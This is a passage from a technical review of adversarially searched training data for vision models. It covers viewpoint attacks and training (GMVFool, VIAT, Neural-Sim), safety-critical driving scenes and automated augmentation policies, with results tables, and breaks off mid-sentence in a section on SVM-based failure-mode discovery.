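ViewFool's slow speed was the first obstacle. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) timed it at eight hours per object on their graphics card in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the same work. At that rate, searching once for each of the 900 training objects would take 300 days. Their replacement, GMVFool, takes three minutes per object, or 45 hours for all of them. Instant-NGP, a faster kind of NeRF, probably accounts for much of the difference.

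GMVFool also changes the shape of the distribution. A classifier may fail on a sofa from above and again from behind, with a range of easy views in between, and one bell curve can't cover both without covering the easy views too. GMVFool uses a weighted mixture of $K$ bell curves:

$$p(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\omega_k\,\mathcal N(u\,|\,\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

Here $u$ is the pose before tanh maps it into range. The search learns the weights $\omega_k$ along with the centres and spreads, so curves that aren't needed for an object can shrink towards zero weight or overlap. For training, $K=15$ worked best.

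Even at three minutes per object, a full search in every epoch would be slow. VIAT runs 50 search steps for every object at the start. In each later epoch, it picks one object per class at random, runs ten more steps for it and keeps the old distributions for the others. With nine training objects per class and 60 epochs, each object gets six or seven updates on average. Most of the training views therefore come from distributions learned against an earlier state of the classifier. The method relies on those distributions being wide enough to keep producing hard views for a while.

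Late in training, the viewpoint distributions narrowed, and the classifier began to overfit to the few views that remained. To counter this, VIAT draws an object's pose from its own distribution half of the time and from that of another object in the same class the other half. Ruan and colleagues justify this sharing with maps of the loss for several sofas, which peak in similar places. Training mixes one rendering with every 32 ImageNet photographs.

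The main comparison includes classifiers trained on renderings from random viewpoints and from each class's usual viewpoints. All figures are accuracies on images of the classes in IM3D, and the attacks use held-out objects.

| Training images added | ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, ViewFool attack | ResNet-50, GMVFool attack | ViT-B/16, GMVFool attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.28% | 8.98% | 29.10% |
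| Usual viewpoints | 85.76% | 16.52% | 19.30% | 46.48% |
| Random viewpoints | 85.82% | 34.80% | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| VIAT, searching with ViewFool | 85.66% | 55.12% | 58.75% | 82.03% |
| VIAT, searching with GMVFool | 85.70% | 59.84% | 59.61% | 83.13% |

VIAT raises ResNet-50's accuracy under the GMVFool attack by 50.6 points. Training on random viewpoints alone gives 24.5 of those points, and the search adds the other 26.1. For ViT-B/16, random viewpoints give 38.2 points and the search adds 15.8. Feedback from the classifier's errors clearly helps by this measure, and it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. But unlike the random baseline, VIAT is trained against this attack, so the comparison favours it.

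Against ResNet-50, GMVFool produced far more varied viewpoints with five bell curves than with one. The entropy rose from −10.17 to −0.69, while the rate of fooling the classifier fell only from 92.1% to 91.6%. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, so only the differences matter.) A rise of 9.5 means the distribution covers roughly 13,000 times the volume, or nearly five times the width in each of the six numbers. Five separate copies of the original curve could have added at most $\log 5$, about 1.6, so the individual curves must also have become much wider.

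If such a wide distribution still fools the classifier nine times in ten, the bad viewpoints must form large regions rather than isolated points. Many random viewpoints would then land in those regions, which would explain why they work so well as training data. Large regions would also explain why the extra variety helped only modestly. Searching with GMVFool instead of ViewFool raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.9 points under the GMVFool attack and by 4.7 points under ViewFool.

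### From renderings to photographs

The gains are smaller on images that were not selected by an attack. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. CO3D, OOWL and MIRO show objects from many sides, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The figures are for ResNet-50.

| Test set | Standard training | Random viewpoints added | VIAT |
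|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |
| CO3D | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| MIRO | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| ImageNet-V | 28.15% | 32.83% | 38.96% |

VIAT gains 50.6 points under its own attack but only 1.5 on ObjectNet. The overall gain depends on the share of images affected as well as how much accuracy improves on them. If the full 50.6 points carried over to photographs from bad viewpoints, and nothing else changed, those photographs would make up only 3% of ObjectNet. That seems too low for a collection designed to vary the viewpoint, so the improvement probably carries over only in part. ObjectNet's backgrounds may also cause errors, and training on renderings of 900 computer models can't do much to fix those.

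The comparison with random viewpoints is more favourable to the search. Random renderings changed accuracy on the first four test sets by 0.2 points or less, while VIAT raised it by 0.7 to 1.5. So the gain seems to come from the search and not just from the extra renderings. But the table has only one figure per method, with no measure of how much repeated training runs vary. The gain on ImageNet-R, where unusual viewpoints are not the main difficulty, is also as large as the gain on ObjectNet, so VIAT may be helping partly for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.

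ImageNet-V+, a larger benchmark, consists of 100,000 renderings that GMVFool found by attacking ViT-B/16. VIAT raised accuracy on it from 11.8% to 75.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 24.0% to 79.3% for Swin-B, but ResNet-50 reached only 31.3% even with VIAT. The best of 40 classifiers without VIAT reached 29.4%. These results need more caution because the benchmark's 1,000 objects come from IM3D, and VIAT's training used nine tenths of that set, while the other classifiers had never seen any of these objects.

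Ruan and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the benchmark. These models match images with text and can classify images without training on the particular classes. In 2023, the largest version of BLIP-2 scored 83.8% on ordinary IM3D images and 57.9% on ImageNet-V+. A small version of CLIP fell from 53.4% to 2.5%. Within each family, larger models had smaller drops.

One of their tests avoids the attack and instead applies randomised smoothing to camera poses, adding noise to an ordinary viewpoint and certifying how far the camera can move without changing the prediction. On the held-out objects, VIAT raised the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 from 41% to 77% and of ViT-B/16 from 78% to 94%. This result is more practical than robustness to the worst pose, because small movements around a normal viewpoint are common in use. However, the comparison leaves out training on random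 viewpoints, which might have done as well.

### Choosing poses by validation loss

VIAT uses no information about where cameras will be placed in use. Neural-Sim, Ge and colleagues' method, gets this information from a labelled validation set and searches for the camera poses whose images make the best training data. Its target model is RetinaNet, an object detector that must find and name household objects such as pitchers, mugs and power drills.

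Neural-Sim divides the circle of camera angles into eight bins of 45 degrees and learns a probability $p_i$ for each. The smooth approximation that stands in for the choice of bin is called Gumbel-softmax:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big[(g_i+\log p_i)/t\big]}{\sum_j\exp\big[(g_j+\log p_j)/t\big]}$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers drawn from a distribution chosen so that bin $i$ has the largest $y_i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. The temperature $t$ is 0.1, low enough that one $y_i$ is usually close to 1. The method then averages the bins' centres, weighted by the $y_i$, and draws an angle from a 45-degree window around the result. If the weights are 0.9 for the second bin (centred on 67.5 degrees) and 0.1 for the third (112.5 degrees), the window is centred on 72 degrees. Every step is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the angle back to the probabilities. The low temperature matters because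 the first and last bins are neighbours on the circle, and an even mixture of the two would point the camera at the opposite side of the object.

The harder part is to find how the probabilities affect the validation loss, since they act only through training. The argument starts from a fully trained detector, where the gradient of the training loss is zero. A small change in the probabilities $\psi$ changes the training images, and the gradient is no longer zero. The weights $w$ must then move to make it zero again, and the curvature matrix $H$ of the training loss gives the size of that move. Multiplying the move by the slope of the validation loss gives

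$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{d\psi}\approx-\Big(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial w\,\partial\psi}\Big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w}$$

In practice the detector trains for only two epochs before each update, so the starting condition holds only roughly.

Computing this formula from left to right would require a matrix with a row for each of the detector's millions of weights and a column for each pixel. Ge and colleagues work from right to left, so each product is a single list of numbers. But this order requires the validation slope before the images exist, and that slope depends on a detector trained on them. They therefore render everything twice, first only to make the images, then again with the same random numbers while tracking gradients.

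A NeRF computes each pixel separately, so the gradient for an image can be computed one patch at a time and summed. Computing the gradient takes 1,910 megabytes of memory for a patch of 32 by 16 pixels and 216 megabytes for one of 8 by 8. With patches of a fixed size, a larger image makes each step slower but doesn't need more memory. In the experiments with synthetic images, one round of rendering, training and backpropagation took about ten minutes.

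### A built-in gap and a real one

The two main alternatives to Neural-Sim are Learning-to-Simulate (2019) and Auto-Sim (2020). Learning-to-Simulate treats rendering and training together as a black box and adjusts the settings with REINFORCE. Auto-Sim introduced the approximate gradient above but still uses REINFORCE for rendering, because ordinary graphics software is not differentiable. Comparing Neural-Sim with Auto-Sim therefore mainly tests the benefit of a differentiable renderer.

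In the largest controlled experiment, Ge and colleagues gave each of 21 objects one distribution of poses in the test images and a completely different one in the initial training images. Without search, the detector scored 68.4% mean average precision. Auto-Sim raised this to 69.3% and Neural-Sim to 82.1%. Average precision rose from 29.0% to 83.5% for the pitcher, but it fell for four objects, including the scissors, from 67.9% to 55.3%.

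Gains were much smaller on YCB-Video, a dataset of real multi-object scenes. The detector trained on a few real images and on NeRF renderings whose poses were initially evenly spread.

| Training data | 10 real images | 25 real images | 10% of the real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.45% | 0.49% | 12.5% |
| With renderings, no search | 12.2% | 21.0% | 47.9% |
| With Learning-to-Simulate | 12.4% | 22.5% | 48.2% |
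| With Auto-Sim | 12.9% | 22.2% | 48.3% |
| With Neural-Sim | 13.1% | 23.0% | 48.9% |

With 25 real images, the renderings add 20.5 points before any search, and Neural-Sim adds another 2.0, only half a point more than Learning-to-Simulate does. With all of the roughly 2,200 real training images, Neural-Sim reaches 58.8%, compared with 58.3% or 58.5% for real images alone (the paper gives both figures).

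The difference between 13.7 points and 2.0 comes largely from how wrong the starting poses were. In a related experiment with photographs, Ge and colleagues found that the learned probabilities ended up matching the poses in the test set regardless of where they started. The search can therefore recover roughly the points lost to a pose mismatch. In a smaller experiment, a pose gap lowered the scores of the pitcher and the drill by about 30 and 10 points, and Neural-Sim recovered about the same amounts. On YCB-Video, an evenly spread starting distribution already includes the right poses, so there is less to recover.

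On YCB-Video, training on all the real images instead of 25 adds more than 35 points. Real images include clutter, partly hidden objects and real lighting, which no choice of camera angle can provide, so most of the gap has little to do with pose. In the controlled experiment, by contrast, Ge and colleagues had given the detector a weakness that lay within the search space. VIAT's large result has a similar explanation, because its attack produces the test images by varying the same six numbers that the training search explores.

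Neural-Sim's advantage in the controlled experiment also depends on having a validation set that shows the poses on which the detector will be used. A developer with the same labelled images might look at them and set the angles by hand. Ge and colleagues labelled the poses by hand in one of their test sets, which had about 1,300 photographs. The search avoids that work and can also adjust less obvious settings such as lighting, where it gained 16 points for the drill and 15 for the banana.

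### After NeRF

Later work still searches a 3D scene but mostly uses other generators. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one photograph of each object, instead of 100. It cuts out the object and fills in the background behind it. A pre-trained network estimates the object's 3D shape, the search rotates, shifts or resizes it, and a diffusion model blends it back into the scene. This brings back the problem of labels, because the network has to generate the sides that the photograph doesn't show. When the search only maximised the loss, it often produced distorted or physically impossible objects, so AdvDreamer adds a naturalness score from a model trained on 120,000 rated images.

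The images it found lowered the recognition performance of models such as OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 by 65% to 80%. They also lowered GPT-4o's performance by nearly half when it described images and answered questions about them. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models are still sensitive to viewpoint. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera reduced the success rate of robot-control models from over 90% to below 30%.

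For whole scenes, many researchers now use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large collection of soft coloured blobs, each with its own position, shape and opacity. The blobs are separate items in a list, so a program can add or move a car, which is difficult when a network's weights encode the whole scene. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that predicts the blobs directly from a car's six cameras in 22 seconds per scene, while older methods that fit each scene separately take about 20 minutes.

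RiskStage then adds a vehicle on a collision course and keeps the scene only if the car could still have avoided the collision. This condition serves as label preservation, since a scene with no safe response has no correct answer to train on. Each usable scene takes 112 seconds to make, 11 to 13 times faster than with video-generation methods. Compared with training on renderings of the original scenes, training on these scenes reduced the collision rates of three driving models by a relative 8.6% to 12.5%. However, the search looks for collisions with the car's recorded path and does not use the driving model, so it is open-loop generation by the definition used here. The results are therefore evidence that dangerous scenes are useful training data, but not that feedback from the model's errors helps.

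*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, October 2026) tested that feedback with two target models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which are planners that turn camera images into a path for the car. In the NeuroNCAP simulator, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions but still failed to react properly. The search could therefore leave out the images, because appearance was not the main problem.

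Seyam and colleagues copy the part of the planner that chooses the path and attach a small network that feeds it the true positions of vehicles and lanes. They then follow the gradient through this stand-in to steer another vehicle towards a collision. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, the search fills a 25-cell grid of timings and approach angles. It rejects the 15% of attacks that leave the car no safe escape. A video generator renders only the final 50 scenes. The search takes about 30 GPU hours and the rendering 70, while a search that rendered every candidate would take about 4,300.

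Training SparseDrive on 50 scenes made against it, mixed with ordinary driving, cut its collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 28.0% to 12.2%. The same approach cut DiffusionDrive's rate from 37.5% to 19.2%. NeuroNCAP's scenarios and renderer differ from those used in training, whereas VIAT's main result came from testing on the same attack it trained with. Seyam and colleagues then swapped the two sets of scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 6.7 points when it trained on SparseDrive's scenes, compared with 18.3 points when it trained on its own, so about two thirds of the benefit came from targeting its own errors. SparseDrive also did better after training on its own scenes, but the difference was smaller.

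These gains vary widely between planners and studies. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reconstructed scenes from recorded drives and made them dangerous. Training on these scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate, also measured in NeuroNCAP, from 52.7% to 28.2%. The starting rate is nearly twice the one Seyam and colleagues reported for SparseDrive, so the two results are not directly comparable. Another planner, UniAD, got much better at predicting safe paths for recorded scenes but improved only modestly when its own steering affected what happened next.

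## Searching augmentation policies

Searching augmentation policies takes far fewer resources than searching viewpoints, because it needs only the labelled training photographs and a standard image library, not a 3D model of every object or scene. This also makes it easy to compare a search for hard settings with randomly chosen settings, which have been hard to beat.

### What a policy does to a photograph

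Suppose one unit of a policy rotates a photograph by 20 degrees with probability 0.7, then raises its contrast by a fixed amount with probability 0.4. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the classifier receives one of four versions: rotated only (42% of the time), rotated with more contrast (28%), unaltered (18%) or with more contrast only (12%).

The size of *AutoAugment*'s search space, $(16\times10\times11)^{10}\approx2.9\times10^{32}$, comes from choosing among 1,760 such variants for each of a policy's ten operations.

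Whether a transformation preserves an image's label depends mostly on its strength. Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* that rotations of up to 30 degrees help in most tasks, but a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9. Shifting a photograph of a giraffe too far can push the animal out of view, leaving an image of empty savanna still labelled "giraffe".

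### AutoAugment and validation accuracy

The search in *AutoAugment* uses a controller, a small recurrent network that makes its choices one after another, each depending on the earlier ones. It makes 30 choices per policy: an operation, a strength and a probability for each of ten positions. One turn of the search goes as follows:

1. The controller outputs a policy.
2. A small image classifier trains from scratch with that policy. For CIFAR-10, it makes 120 passes over 4,000 images.
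3. The classifier's accuracy on separate validation images becomes the controller's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the controller's choices more probable if the reward was better than the recent average, and less probable if it was worse.

The controller tries about 15,000 policies on each dataset. For CIFAR-10 this took 5,000 GPU hours, or about 20 GPU minutes per policy. The search then combines the five best policies into one with 25 units, and the full-sized classifier trains with this combined policy.

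Because the reward is validation accuracy rather than loss, the search tends to select operations that suit the data. Colour inversion was among the most common choices for house numbers, where the digit only has to differ from its background, but Cubuk and colleagues found that successful CIFAR-10 policies almost never used it.

On ImageNet, the learned policy raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. On CIFAR-10, the larger Wide-ResNet-28-10 had an error rate of 2.6% with the learned policy and 3.1% with policies drawn at random. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, also gave 3.1% without any policy. These results suggested that the search helped, but each random policy tested was a fixed set of operations, whereas later random methods make a new choice for every image.

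### Adversarial AutoAugment and training loss

*Adversarial AutoAugment* keeps the controller but rewards it for raising the loss of the target model during training. One epoch goes as follows:

1. The controller outputs eight policies. It chooses only operations and strengths, because Zhang and colleagues thought that applying operations with a probability would delay the feedback. This reduces the search space to about $1.1\times10^{22}$ policies.
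2. The program makes eight copies of each batch of training images and applies a different policy to each copy.
3. The target model takes one training step on all eight copies together.
4. At the end of the epoch, the program rewards each policy according to how high its average loss was compared with the others.
5. REINFORCE then makes the harder policies more probable.

As the target model improves, the search adapts to it and the chosen strengths gradually increase. Zhang and colleagues kept all strengths within a moderate range to ensure that training converges.

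The error rates were lower than *AutoAugment*'s on every network they tested, including these:

| Dataset and network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | Adversarial AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.87% | 2.68% | 1.90% |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 2.67% | 1.48% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 18.80% | 17.09% | 15.49% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet | 13.99% | 10.67% | 10.42% |
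| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.69% | 22.37% | 20.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-200 | 21.52% | 20.00% | 18.68% |

(CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *AutoAugment* needed 15,000 GPU hours for the search and 160 for the final training. The adversarial version needed 1,280 in total, hence the twelvefold reduction. But *AutoAugment* needs only one search, since the learned policy also works for other networks. Training a second network then takes 160 GPU hours with *AutoAugment* and 1,280 with the adversarial method, because of the eight copies.

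The copies also make the error rates hard to compare, because *AutoAugment* trained on one version of each batch. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Using eight copies with standard augmentation and a different learning-rate schedule lowered the error from 23.69% to 22.70%. Random policies lowered it to 21.68%, and the adversarial controller lowered it to 20.60%. Feedback from the model's errors accounts for 1.08 points, about a third of the total improvement. The adversarial result varied by only about 0.15 points over five runs, which is good evidence that the feedback helped on ImageNet.

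It is less clear that the feedback has to come from the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues recorded the policies chosen while ResNet-50 trained and reused them for ResNet-200. ResNet-200's error was 19.05% with these policies, 18.68% with its own controller and 20.00% with *AutoAugment*. The recorded policies therefore gave about 70% of the controller's improvement over *AutoAugment* without any feedback from ResNet-200. Reusing the ImageNet policies for Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 gave only about 30% of the improvement.

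### Random policies

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the search to two numbers. For each image, it picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at the same strength $M$. A developer tries a few combinations of $N$ and $M$ and keeps the one with the best validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10, five combinations were enough. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 77.6% accuracy with either RandAugment or *AutoAugment*, while the larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.0% with RandAugment and 84.4% with AutoAugment.

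*RandAugment* argues that *AutoAugment* tunes its policies for the wrong task. The best augmentation strength increased with the size of the network and, to the researchers' surprise, with the size of the training set. A policy tuned for a small network and 4,000 images is therefore likely to be too weak for a large network and a full dataset. RandAugment still uses feedback from validation images, but it can tune its two numbers on the full task.

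Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the feedback as well. TrivialAugment picks one operation and one strength at random for each image, so it is fully open-loop and has nothing to tune. ResNet-50 reached 78.1% on ImageNet, with a margin of 0.3 points. Müller and Hutter then copied the training set-up of *Adversarial AutoAugment*, including the eight versions of each batch:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial AutoAugment | TrivialAugment |
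|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 98.10% ± 0.15 | 98.04% ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.15% ± 0.12 | 98.12% ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.51% ± 0.18 | 84.62% ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.90% ± 0.15 | 86.02% ± 0.13 |

All four differences are within the margins of error. On these benchmarks, random choices over a wide range of strengths did as well as choices guided by the model's errors. The comparison doesn't cover ImageNet, so it doesn't explain the 1.08-point gain there.

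Random choice still depends on human knowledge, because people decided which operations to include. When Müller and Hutter added blurring, smoothing and two kinds of mirroring to the original 16 operations, TrivialAugment's accuracy on house numbers fell from 98.0% to 97.6%. The best strengths also varied with the data. Always using the maximum strength reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 83.5% to 83.0% but slightly improved it on house numbers.

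### Choosing the hardest policy exactly

If random policies do as well as adversarial ones, the controller may not have been very adversarial. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, point out that when one policy has a higher loss than all the others, a controller that maximised the loss would always choose it. The published records of *Adversarial AutoAugment* show that its controller instead chose among the operations almost evenly.

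They therefore replaced the controller with an exhaustive search. At the end of every epoch, the program measured the average loss under every policy on the whole training set and selected the hardest policy. They limited the search to 15 operations and five strengths to make it feasible. They also tried schedules that mix hard and easy policies, estimating the loss from 128 images and 500 policies to reduce computation. All the tests used Wide-ResNet-28-10, with one or two copies of each batch and five training runs.

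The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline with Cutout, which scored 96.8% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on CIFAR-100.

| Choice of policies | CIFAR-10, one copy | CIFAR-10, two copies | CIFAR-100, one copy | CIFAR-100, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Always the hardest | −1.1 | – | −0.8 | – |
| One hard copy, one easy copy | – | +0.8 | – | +0.9 |
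| Easy, then hard, then easy again | +0.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

Always choosing the hardest policy was worse than using no policy at all. This method used the top strengths 77% of the time, compared with less than 30% for *Adversarial AutoAugment*, and rotation, inversion and brightness made up more than half of the operations it chose. Returning to easy images at the end of training worked better, but it beat random choice only once, by 0.1 points.

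Blaas and colleagues conjecture that *Adversarial AutoAugment* works because its controller is a poor maximiser. REINFORCE is noisy and the target model keeps changing, so the controller chooses fairly randomly, with a slight drift towards harder images as training goes on.

The experiment shows that solving the min-max problem more exactly can make a classifier worse. Hardness alone may not be responsible, because applying the single hardest policy for a whole epoch also removes most of the variety. A fairer test of hardness would choose at random among, say, the hardest tenth of policies. The conjecture also doesn't easily explain Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet result, in which fully random policies did worse than the controller's. A mild drift towards harder images could explain that difference, but the drift would still be a benefit of feedback.

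Zhang and colleagues had noticed the mixture of weak and strong operations themselves. Weak operations were still common at the end of training, which they took as a sign that the controller wasn't simply spoiling the images.

A later method makes the preference for hard images deliberately mild. Kuriyama (2023), in *LatentAugment*, applies up to six random policies to each image and gives policy $z$ the weight

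$$\tilde h_z=\frac{e^{-h_z/\sigma}}{\sum_k e^{-h_k/\sigma}}$$

where $h_z$ is larger when the classifier gives the correct label a higher probability under that policy. The $h_z$ for one image add up to 1. In the main experiments $\sigma$ is 1, so the hardest version of an image can never count more than $e\approx2.7$ times as much as the easiest. For example, if there are two equally common policies and the classifier gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69.

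With six policies per image, Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached 98.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.1% for *Adversarial AutoAugment*, using a bit more than half the training compute. The difference is small, and Kuriyama's list of operations also includes Mixup, which blends two training images and wasn't available to the adversarial controller. The result fits the idea that slightly favoring hard images is safe, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so.

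### Keeping the image recognisable

An augmentation policy can maximise the loss most directly by destroying the image, for example by turning it completely black. *TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022) describes this as the basic weakness of adversarial augmentation. Earlier methods avoid it with hand-tuned limits, such as Zhang and colleagues' restriction to moderate augmentation strengths, or a cap on how hard an image may become.

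TeachAugment uses a second classifier, the teacher, to judge whether the image is still recognisable. The search maximises the difference between two losses:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_w(a_\phi(x)),y)-L(f_{\hat w}(a_\phi(x)),y)\big]$$

Here $a_\phi$ is the augmentation with settings $\phi$, $f_w$ is the target model and $f_{\hat w}$ is the teacher. Suppose both classifiers give each of the seven camera-trap labels a probability of 1/7 for a black image. Both losses are then 1.95 and the difference is zero. For a tilted, darkened giraffe, the target model might give the correct label a probability of 0.3 and the teacher 0.8, for losses of 1.20 and 0.22. Loss maximisation would select the black image because 1.95 is more than 1.20, but TeachAugment would select the giraffe because its difference in losses is 0.98.

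A running average of the target model's own weights over recent training steps worked best as the teacher. A larger network trained in advance did no better on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. However, the averaged model shares most of the target model's lasting weaknesses. The objective favours images that the target model gets wrong but the averaged model gets right. If neither can recognise a giraffe at dusk, their losses on such an image are similar, so producing it does little to improve the objective.

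Suzuki also replaced the list of operations with two small networks, one that changes colours and one that shifts, rotates, stretches or slants the image. Both are differentiable, so the search can follow the gradient. This made it possible to compare objectives while keeping everything else the same:

| Objective, with Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 3.1% | 18.4% |
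| Maximise the loss | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Maximise the loss up to a moving cap | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| TeachAugment | 2.5% | 16.8% |

Unrestricted loss maximisation again did worse than no search. Suzuki's colour network can in principle turn a photograph into almost any other image, so the risk of making images unrecognisable is greater than with a fixed list of operations. Still, the table supports the claim that hard examples help as long as something keeps them recognisable.

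TeachAugment's search stalls when the target model is very confident, because the gradient of the model's loss is then close to zero. Suzuki fixed this by replacing the loss with a similar function that is steep at that point. In a test on CIFAR-100, this change reduced the error from 18.7%, which was slightly worse than with no search, to 17.4%.

Random choice remains competitive here too. TrivialAugment's error rates were 15.7% on CIFAR-100 with the same network and 21.9% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, while TeachAugment's were 16.8% and 22.2%. Training with TeachAugment also took about three times as long as usual. On a street-scene task that requires a label for every pixel, TeachAugment beat TrivialAugment by 0.5 to 1.3 points on all three networks, but RandAugment matched TeachAugment or came within 0.1 points of it on two of them.

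Fast AutoAugment (2019), as Müller and Hutter describe it, trains a classifier on unaugmented photographs, then searches for policies under which that classifier still recognises new photographs. It therefore prefers easy images, the opposite of *Adversarial AutoAugment*. In Müller and Hutter's tests, it reached 97.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as *AutoAugment* (97.3%), which searches for policies that give good validation accuracy, and TrivialAugment (97.5%), which does no search. Since the three results are so similar, most of the benefit probably comes from the variety of augmentations that all three methods provide.

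### What the operations cannot change

All these operations rearrange, recolour or cover the pixels of an existing photograph. They can darken or tilt the savanna, but they can't put the giraffe in snow or show its other side. This limits which variations a classifier can learn to ignore. *LatentAugment* (2023), a GAN method unrelated to Kuriyama's method of the same name, gives this limit as a reason to search a latent space instead of relying on a list of pre-defined transformations.

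This violates the first premise, that the generator can reach the model's real errors. If the classifier recognises zebras partly by the grass behind them, rotating the photograph rotates the grass too, so the association between zebras and grass remains.

The benefits can still extend somewhat beyond the original test images. On a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, PyramidNet's error rate was 7.7% with standard augmentation and 4.4% with *AutoAugment*. But the new test set was meant to replicate the original, so the distribution shift is much milder than that from moving a camera trap to a new location.

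### Augmentation in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep the random choice of operations and use feedback to set their strength. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores the complexity of each training image and adjusts the augmentation to match. With ResNet-50 it reached 78.31% on ImageNet, 0.2 points more than TrivialAugment, a difference within TrivialAugment's margin of error. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (2019) reached a higher 79.4%, but it used eight copies of every batch.

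In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) argue that random augmentation has a different weakness under distribution shift. Some random changes conflict, so learning from one can make the network forget some of what it learned from another. They report strong results from reducing this forgetting, without a compute-intensive search for targeted augmentations.

*Ctrl-A* (Christensen, Bench and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of augmentation to keep the loss on augmented training images at about twice the loss on ordinary validation images. Every five epochs, it strengthens the augmentation if the ratio of the two losses is too low and weakens it if the ratio is too high.

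Each operation also has its own strength limit, set by how much it reduces validation accuracy. For example, if the current threshold is 80% of normal accuracy and a 20-degree rotation reduces accuracy from 95% to 76%, rotations can go up to 20 degrees. An operation that hardly affects the classifier can be applied at full strength. Ctrl-A therefore makes training harder overall but restricts the operations on which the classifier does worst, whereas loss maximisation would use them more.

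In the standard set-up with Wide-ResNet-28-10, Ctrl-A scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, against 97.6% for TrivialAugment with the same operations. Ctrl-A led by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, which is within the margins of error, and by 0.2 points on house numbers, which is a clear difference on that dataset.

Christensen and colleagues argue that the usual CIFAR-10 test hides differences between methods because it adds Cutout to every image, and Cutout happens to bring TrivialAugment close to the loss ratio that Ctrl-A targets. Without Cutout and with longer training, Ctrl-A reached 98.2% and TrivialAugment 97.9%. Part of that gap came from Ctrl-A applying two operations per image, since it scored 98.0% with one. Feedback seems most useful when nobody has already found a good augmentation strength by hand.

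Language models can now write augmentation programs, so augmentations are no longer limited to a fixed list of operations. In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) compared such programs with the best of 6,000 random combinations of standard operations. After 20 epochs of training, the best programs reached 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.3% on CIFAR-100, while the best random combinations reached 81.2% and 50.3%. TrivialAugment scored 80.4% and 48.1%, but it had only one attempt, while the other methods could choose the best of several. Every result comes from a single run, and 20 epochs is a tenth of the usual training time on these benchmarks.

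To save computing, Shrestha and colleagues ranked all the candidates by accuracy after one epoch, then trained the top ones for 20. On house numbers, the early score predicted final accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. With the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation was close to zero. They point out that choosing the best of thousands by such a score tends to select the candidates whose scores are most inflated. A search that rewards validation accuracy, as *AutoAugment* does, can therefore still choose poor training data if it measures that accuracy too early.

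## Finding a model's failure modes with a support vector machine

A text-to-image model can put a giraffe in snow, which image operations cannot do, but somebody has to know to ask for snow. The searches described so far return individual hard images, and one hard image gives little indication of what made it hard. A giraffe photograph might have a high loss because it is dark, blurred or mislabeled. A failure mode is easier to act on because the feature its images share can be named. If the classifier fails on most giraffes photographed at night, the developer can use the prompt "a photo of a giraffe at night" to generate as many new examples as they want.

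### From mistakes to a direction

Jain and colleagues look for such shared features with a linear SVM for each class. The target model first classifies a validation set. CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, then converts each validation image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works as a point in space. CLIP can embed sentences in the same space, and it places an image close to the sentences that describe it. The SVM comes from solving

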